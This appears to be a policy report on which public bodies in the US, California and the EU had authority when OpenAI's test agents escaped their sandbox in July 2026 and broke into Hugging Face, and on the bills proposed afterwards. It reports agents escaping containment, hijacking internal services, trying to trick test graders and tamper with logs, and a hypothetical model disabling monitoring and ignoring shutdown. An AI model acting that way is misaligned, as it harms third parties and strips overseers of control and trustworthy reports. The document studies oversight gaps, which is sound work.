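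Commerce could stop the models, but its letter set no safety test for Fable 5 to pass and gave no criteria for lifting the ban, so the terms of the model's return came out of private negotiation. Anthropic's promises bind no other company, and Commerce's main way to enforce them is to threaten another ban. Existing law offers a better option. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a temporary classification covering any model that has them. Developers would then know the limit before launch, though BIS would still need to answer the argument that access is not an export.

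The two provisions did not require Commerce to look for dangerous models or to act on this one, which came to its attention because a company with access to Fable 5 raised the alarm. Neither provision suits a loss of control over a model, which can happen without any export, as with the hypothetical model in Texas. If Commerce restricted such a model anyway, as it did Mythos 5 in June, the restriction would immediately bar the company's foreign engineers from helping to regain control.

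## Who had authority when AI agents escaped a test in July 2026

A month after the export order on Anthropic's models, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI was running the agents on its own research network for its own purposes, with no export, sale or customer involved. The episode is therefore a test of whether any public body has authority when a company loses control of its AI agents.

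### From the first warning to disclosure

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a more capable research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) says it switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own, and confined them to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet.

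The agents found a route anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in to get them, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's later technical report shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages in an internal software store, and some reach the internet |
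| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but the on-call team lets the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of the software store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system attacked it |
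| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group METR. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible.

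This was a limited loss of control. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing, and it began to do so on 20 July. For most of the twelve days before that, the people who had the power to stop the agents did not know there was a problem.

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also included incidents at Google and Meta. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

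### What each body could require

Eight public bodies or programmes had some connection to the OpenAI breach. The table lists what each could *require* of a developer, but not help or cooperation that a company may decline.

| Body or programme | Before a breach | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Nothing, unless it suspects a crime | Searches and seizures, with a warrant | Evidence for a prosecution, if a person had the necessary intent |
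| CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Nothing | Nothing | Incident reports from critical industries, once its rule is in force |
| FTC | Written reports on business practices | A halt, if a court agrees | Documents, and an order if it proves a violation |
| SEC | Yearly disclosure of how a listed company manages cyber risk | Nothing | Prompt disclosure by a listed company, if investors would care |
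| CAISI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House framework (Executive Order 14409) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Nothing | A report on a "critical safety incident" |
| EU AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | Documents, and access to a model for evaluation | Measures to reduce risk, or limits on the model's sale in the EU | A report on a "serious incident", with fines for failing to file one |

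The FBI enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that a foreign government would probably have violated the Act if it had done what the agents did. But the Act's hacking offences generally require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer or knowingly sent it harmful code. An agent is not a legal person, and nothing published so far suggests that an OpenAI employee meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Even the offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. Prosecutors might argue that staff who kept the test running after the June alert deliberately ignored the danger, but that would fall well short of showing that they intended a break-in.

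CISA could become an important recipient of incident reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical industries to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The company that suffers the incident must report it. For a break-in at Hugging Face, that would naturally be Hugging Face, though OpenAI's agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems. The law does not let CISA inspect a developer's test environment in advance.

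Before the escape, the FTC had the broadest power to demand information. It could have ordered developers to describe how they contain dangerous models, as it ordered chatbot companies in 2025 to describe their safety testing. After the escape, it could treat careless containment as an unfair practice, by analogy with Wyndham's careless data security. But it would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the main victim was a technology company. A deception case would be simpler if OpenAI had misled customers about its safeguards.

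The SEC's rule is meant to inform investors. Since December 2023, it has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule does not bind privately held companies, and it might not require a large listed developer to disclose a frightening escape that cost the company very little.

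CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers and has no statutory power to require these agreements. The White House framework is also voluntary and concerns models that a company plans to release. The research model behind most of the attack was not intended for release. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien recommend clarifying that the framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

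OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and planned the general release for 9 July. On 8 July, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests reached the internet. The government was focused on how customers might use the new model, but OpenAI's own version, which had fewer safeguards, was about to take part in an attack that no customer had requested.

Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, might have helped. But under the rule Commerce proposed for it, companies would have answered questions only quarterly, which is slow for an attack that lasted three days.

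### California's four categories

Three states have passed laws to fill a gap left by the federal government. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define the term identically. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

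In summary, the definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

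The first category did not apply because nobody was hurt. Because it requires an injury, a developer whose model weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report the theft under this category until it injured somebody, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

The second category seems closer to what happened. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents did both. But the definition also requires that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the breach fell far below those thresholds.

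The third category uses the words "loss of control" and again requires death or injury. Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena analyzed the remaining category, deception, element by element. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to finish the test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have simply used every means available, and no public evidence at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

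Whether the breach took place "outside" an evaluation is open to interpretation. According to KQED, California's law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking. Their reading fits the law's wording better. It also better fits the exclusion's purpose, which is to spare developers from filing a report each time they deliberately try to make a model deceive and succeed.

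The hardest element to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach quite remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and noted that nearly any improvement in a model's abilities adds to what could go wrong. But there is a reasonable argument that the breach did show increased risk. OpenAI called it the first known case of its kind and warned that stronger attacks by groups of agents were a "credible near-term threat". If an unprompted attack on a real company does not show increased risk, it is hard to say what would, short of a disaster.

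California officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The best evidence of deception came out more than two weeks later. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had spent days trying to trick the software that scored the test and had tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt describes. This makes the deception element considerably easier to satisfy, though the increase in catastrophic risk would still be disputed. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If that period began on 20 July, it had ended by the time the investigators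 published. The law requires a company to decide whether its model was deceptive before filing a report, but outsiders usually can't investigate until they have one.

The investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A government inspector with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

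The state would not have learned much from an incident report, either. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Before any harm occurs, the law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must address the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer writes its own framework, and the office has no power to reject one or to order better containment.

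State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. His claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when a critical control failed, even if nobody was hurt. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach qualified. The bigger difference from SB 53 was that SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

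### Europe's "serious incident"

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to Foo. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act, but similar incidents in future may not be.

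The reason for doubt lies in the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an "AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

The list suits failures of "high-risk" AI systems, such as a medical device that misses a tumour or a hiring program that discriminates. The Commission had these products in mind when it proposed the Act in 2021. In 2025, it published draft guidance on reporting their failures under a separate article (European Commission). Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, and used the same definition of a serious incident for them.

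The change from systems to models may not matter much here, because OpenAI had given its models tools and software to act with, which arguably made the agents AI systems. The list of outcomes is a bigger obstacle, because a break-in does not count as a serious incident on its own. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. A lawyer could still argue that the stolen data and compromised servers were serious harm to property, or that any exposure of personal data affected fundamental rights.

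The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fills much of this gap. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It tells developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, within five days. The Commission has since issued a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

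OpenAI therefore had good reasons to tell the AI Office. The code asked for reports on breaches of this kind, and one of the two models was a commercial product. A developer also has an incentive to be forthcoming early with an office that it expects to regulate it for years. On 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the office gained authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the office could only engage with developers informally until then. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

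Other incidents exposed the weakness in the definition. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The company eventually filed a formal report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed no report on the RubyGems incident, although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

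In October the Commission used its new powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the requests, raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

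The companies can reasonably argue that the Act does not cover the research model behind most of the attack, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this model was never going to be released. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", and that attacking someone else's servers is no longer a laboratory test. The second point seems right as common sense, but courts have not ruled on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach gives the AI Office a stronger case for authority, which it would lack if the next escape involved only an unreleased model.

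### Drift in laws written for AI

The AI Act dates from 2024 and SB 53 from 2025, but even these recent laws were a poor fit for the first major escape. Their definitions of an incident mostly require the kinds of damage associated with finished products, such as injuries and destroyed property. By July 2026, a model could do something alarming inside its developer's network, and then inside a third party's, without causing any of that damage.

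This is partly policy drift and partly the result of a compromise. SB 53 left out several of SB 1047's requirements, as Mission Local notes, and KQED reports that legislators softened the second bill after industry objected. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when the legislature passed it. That gap therefore existed from the start, but its consequences grew as models became able to carry out long attacks with no human directing them. Britain's AI Security Institute had already measured that trend in GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models, according to OpenAI.

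Hacker and colleagues argued that a law drifts less when its design encourages updating. The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires a yearly review of definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but not of what counts as a critical safety incident, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot widen that definition by regulation. Arnold and Llerena propose giving agencies that power and basing reporting on whether an event gives the public new information about risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen the law.

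The EU has been better at updating its rules. Without waiting for legislators to amend the Act, it added cyberattacks to the incidents that developers should report under its code of practice. However, only companies that sign the code promise to follow it.

### Punishing a breach and supervising a test

People who doubt that there is a gap in oversight can point to California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November under statutes that are not specific to AI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices, deceiving the public about its safety and creating a public nuisance. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company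 had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the June and July alerts support that. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said California had singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Both accounts can be true, but other companies' failures do not excuse a developer that saw its agents take control of an internal service and restarted the tests two days later.

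The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, though courts often restrict claims for purely financial losses. A claim under the federal hacking law would be harder, because that law lets victims sue but excludes claims for negligent software design.

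Liability has advantages over a new regulator. It applies to unreleased models as well as commercial ones, even if nobody predicted this kind of accident. The prospect of paying for damage gives every developer, including those no agency has heard of, a reason to secure its tests. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records. If Bonta wins, the judge can order OpenAI to change its practices, much as the FTC's settlements put companies under privacy orders for years.

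The penalties Bonta is seeking are modest, at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by each misleading statement or each person it reached, and the state is also asking for restitution. But Hugging Face caught the intruders within days and its losses appear to have been limited, so ordinary damages would not reflect how much worse the attack could have been.

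The more basic problem is that Bonta's office acted after OpenAI had made the decisions that mattered. The office filed its complaint four months after the breach, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that when the first alert reached OpenAI on 27 June, its on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They removed the access they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time.

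No public body had a right to know about any of this. If the law had required OpenAI to report the compromise it discovered on 5 July, a 15-day deadline like California's would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet and three days before they entered Hugging Face. An official who read the report at once might have asked why the tests were running again. But no agency in the table had clear authority to suspend an internal test on safety grounds, unless it could persuade a court that OpenAI was already breaking the law.

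Several agencies had authority over the consequences of loss of control, and the EU's AI Office now has some authority over its causes, at least for models on the European market. The statement that no agency is responsible for loss of control is therefore somewhat too broad. But in the United States, nobody was responsible for checking in advance whether a developer could contain the models it was testing, or for deciding when a failed test should stop.

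Giving an agency that task has drawbacks. OpenAI was running the test to learn how dangerous its models were, and a developer that had to report every surprise might look for fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing requirements so that a company cannot avoid reports by testing less, and they would let companies combine and anonymize less serious incidents. An inspector would also need enough expertise to recognize what OpenAI's own security staff missed. Even so, the company whose servers the agents attacked had no say in whether the test was safe enough to run, and it learned of the danger only when it detected the break-in.

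## Competing plans for overseeing frontier AI in 2026

On 21 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, unveiled a bill that would make companies report a loss of control to the Commerce Department. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the representatives had started work on the bill well before the breach. By early December, Congress had passed neither this bill nor any of its rivals. The plans differ on who should oversee the developers of frontier models and when an official should be able to stop a model.

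### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began by releasing a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers would have to publish a safety framework addressing risks such as a model in internal use getting around human oversight. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

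The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), lead author of the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 review of existing powers, considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

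The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept the safety provisions and dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would apply to developers once they start training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from President Biden's 2023 order, and would require them to report serious incidents and publish a safety report with each new model.

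Bigger companies have more duties. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must follow a published safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and send the under secretary regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety measures at least every six months.

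The FRONTIER Act improves on the state laws most clearly in its definition of a critical safety incident. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but the bill counts any loss of control or theft of model weights. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so companies and the under secretary could disagree about how long a model must ignore its operators before the term applies.

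### Powers to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day.

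These rules respond to several weaknesses of the June export letter to Anthropic. An order would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending the restriction and, if the problem could be fixed, explain what the developer needed to do. No official, including the President, could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This limit might not prevent another export letter, because the Commerce Department could argue that foreign military intelligence, which it cited in June, is a different reason from catastrophic risk.

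Two days after the FRONTIER Act appeared, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shorter bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

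In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would give developers a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests, and they had not published a text by mid-September.

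### The plans after the November elections

In early October, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton and the White House science office for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks. A task force can get agencies to share information and use the powers they have, but the President cannot give it statutory powers that Congress has not granted.

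Cantwell published her own plan on 7 October. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable safety standards. These standards would have to address loss of human control and agents that escape from secure test environments. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them.

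In November, Trahan proposed revisions to the House plan, including an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The July bill had provided for an under secretary but authorized no money for the job, apart from fees to pay for a register of large developers.

Three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as combining safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the bill, states could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

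California is also reconsidering its own law, and Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 came with proposed changes to the state's reporting rules. For an escape like OpenAI's, the most useful change would be to require reports of a loss of control even if no one has been injured, as the FRONTIER Act would. But if that Act passed, it would probably override the amended California rule.

| Plan | Who would oversee developers | What it would cover | Main powers |
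|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary of commerce | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | Incident reports, audits, fines and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The most advanced AI systems | Emergency orders |
| Senate talks | Undecided | The most capable models | A duty of care and a power to block releases |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, as author of the standards | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | An independent audit before release |
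| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government, with states free to go further | Frontier models | Incident reports, penalties and emergency orders |
| Super Intelligence Force | The director of national intelligence, as chair | Whatever existing laws cover | Coordination of existing agencies |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it has been since 23 July. Like the CLARITY Act, all these bills will lapse if they do not pass by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them in a Democratic Congress. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair, which gives her framework better prospects than it had when she published it.

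### The case for relying on existing law

People who think existing law is enough can point to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general statutes that also cover unreleased models. California's AI-specific law, only a year old, did not require a report of the same breach. A detailed new statute could become outdated just as quickly, and its paperwork could slow down companies whose models had caused no trouble.

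OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that companies have already made voluntary commitments to the White House and let CAISI evaluate models before release. OpenAI presents these arrangements as the foundations of a new federal framework, but a sceptic of legislation could reasonably ask what a statute would add.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent evaluations, including of models that companies use only internally.

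The coalition has the better argument on containment, because no American agency had the right to check OpenAI's test environment before the July breach, and a lawsuit was possible only afterward.

### Adding to the agencies that exist

A middle position would keep the existing agencies, assign someone to coordinate them and fill specific gaps. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach. The Commerce Department already employs CAISI's testers, so a new under secretary would not have to recruit a whole staff. In June a House committee also advanced Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The agencies that regulate medical devices and cars could continue as before.

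The main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it would give developers a single federal rulebook at the expense of state law. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors defend a uniform standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. General state laws would remain in force, so California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI.

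This ban is narrower than the June draft's restriction on state laws, but it has no three-year limit. It would also start without delay, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If courts read the ban as the sponsors describe it, companies could spend months with no duty to report incidents to the states or the federal government. Congress could easily fix this by letting state rules apply until the federal ones take effect.

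Industry could also capture the verifiers, because developers would choose who verifies their models' safety, and a verifier that depends on a few rich clients has reason to keep them happy. The bill includes independence rules and lets the under secretary revoke a verifier's licence, but it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar proposal, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

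Employees could provide a check on both the developer and its verifier. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill omits them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the omission. The July bill would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a safety incident. But the under secretary would not have to read the report, and the bill would not stop the company from firing an employee who made one.

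### A licence before release

Some legislators want developers to prove that a model is safe before they sell it, as drug companies must. The developer knows the most about its model and has the money to test it, so it makes sense to ask the developer for the evidence. A fine after the fact would also be a poor remedy if the model had helped someone make a biological weapon. If Congress wrote the requirement into a statute, the major questions doctrine would not be the obstacle it would be for an FTC licence.

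In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that Congress would also receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include a licensing system or a new agency. An earlier bill, in the previous U.S. Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office.

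A licensing office with too few testers can slow innovation, because harmless models must wait for approval along with dangerous ones. Congress could set a deadline after which the developer may release the model anyway, but then an overworked office would let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology found this second problem in the proposal it reviewed, under which CAISI would test every frontier model but could not block any. The strength of the testing requirement would depend on CAISI's ability to keep up.

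The power to block a model is also open to political misuse. Given the administration's clashes with Anthropic in 2026, officials could plausibly use a licensing law to pressure a company they disliked each time it had a new model. A public test and a quick route to court would make that harder, but some of the 2026 plans are weak on court access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could not challenge the evidence for a provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final order. It could have a hearing in the meantime, but before the department that had issued the provisional order.

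### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most AI safety laws cover only models that are powerful enough, usually judged by the number of operations used to train them. That number has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large developer as a company instead, based on something like its total spending on AI research and development.

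Their approach also suits risks that arise inside a developer. How a company guards its model weights, monitors its internal agents and responds to security alerts depends more on how the company works than on any one model. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the July attack, and a regulator that looked only at each finished model would have missed them. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls as well as its individual loans.

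The objection to regulating by company size is that size is also a proxy for danger, and it can go out of date. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers depend on both spending and revenue, so a developer that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would not count as large. It would have to report incidents but would need no safety framework, outside audit or regular summaries of internal risks. Those duties would be most useful for a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself.

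The bill also lets the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law. This would be policy drift, and the drafters could prevent most of it by letting the under secretary lower the thresholds too.

### An unreleased model that harms no one

Suppose a large developer has a new model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that it uses only to write and run research software. One weekend, the model disables a monitoring program and keeps its jobs running after engineers try to stop them. The engineers regain control on Monday. The model never reaches an outside computer, and nobody is hurt.

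| Plan | Would the government learn of it? | Who could order a correction? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours of the developer's having good reason to believe it lost control | The commerce secretary if the risk is catastrophic and imminent, or a court if the developer broke its own safety framework |
| Senate talks | Only if the final bill requires reports on internal use | Nobody, if the power covers only releases |
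| Cantwell's framework | Probably, since it calls for reports of serious failures | Whoever Congress chose to enforce the standards |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Probably, if the final definition of an incident does not require harm | Officials with emergency authority, if the danger is serious and immediate |
| Super Intelligence Force | Only if the developer volunteers the information | Nobody, unless another law applies |

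Under current California law, the developer would probably not have to file an incident report, because nobody was hurt and it could deny that the model's deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hawley-Blumenthal tests would not apply, because they come before a sale and this model is not for sale. The AI Kill Switch Act would be more useful, because it would require the developer to be able to shut the model down. But Homeland Security could order emergency action only if the system could cause catastrophic harm.

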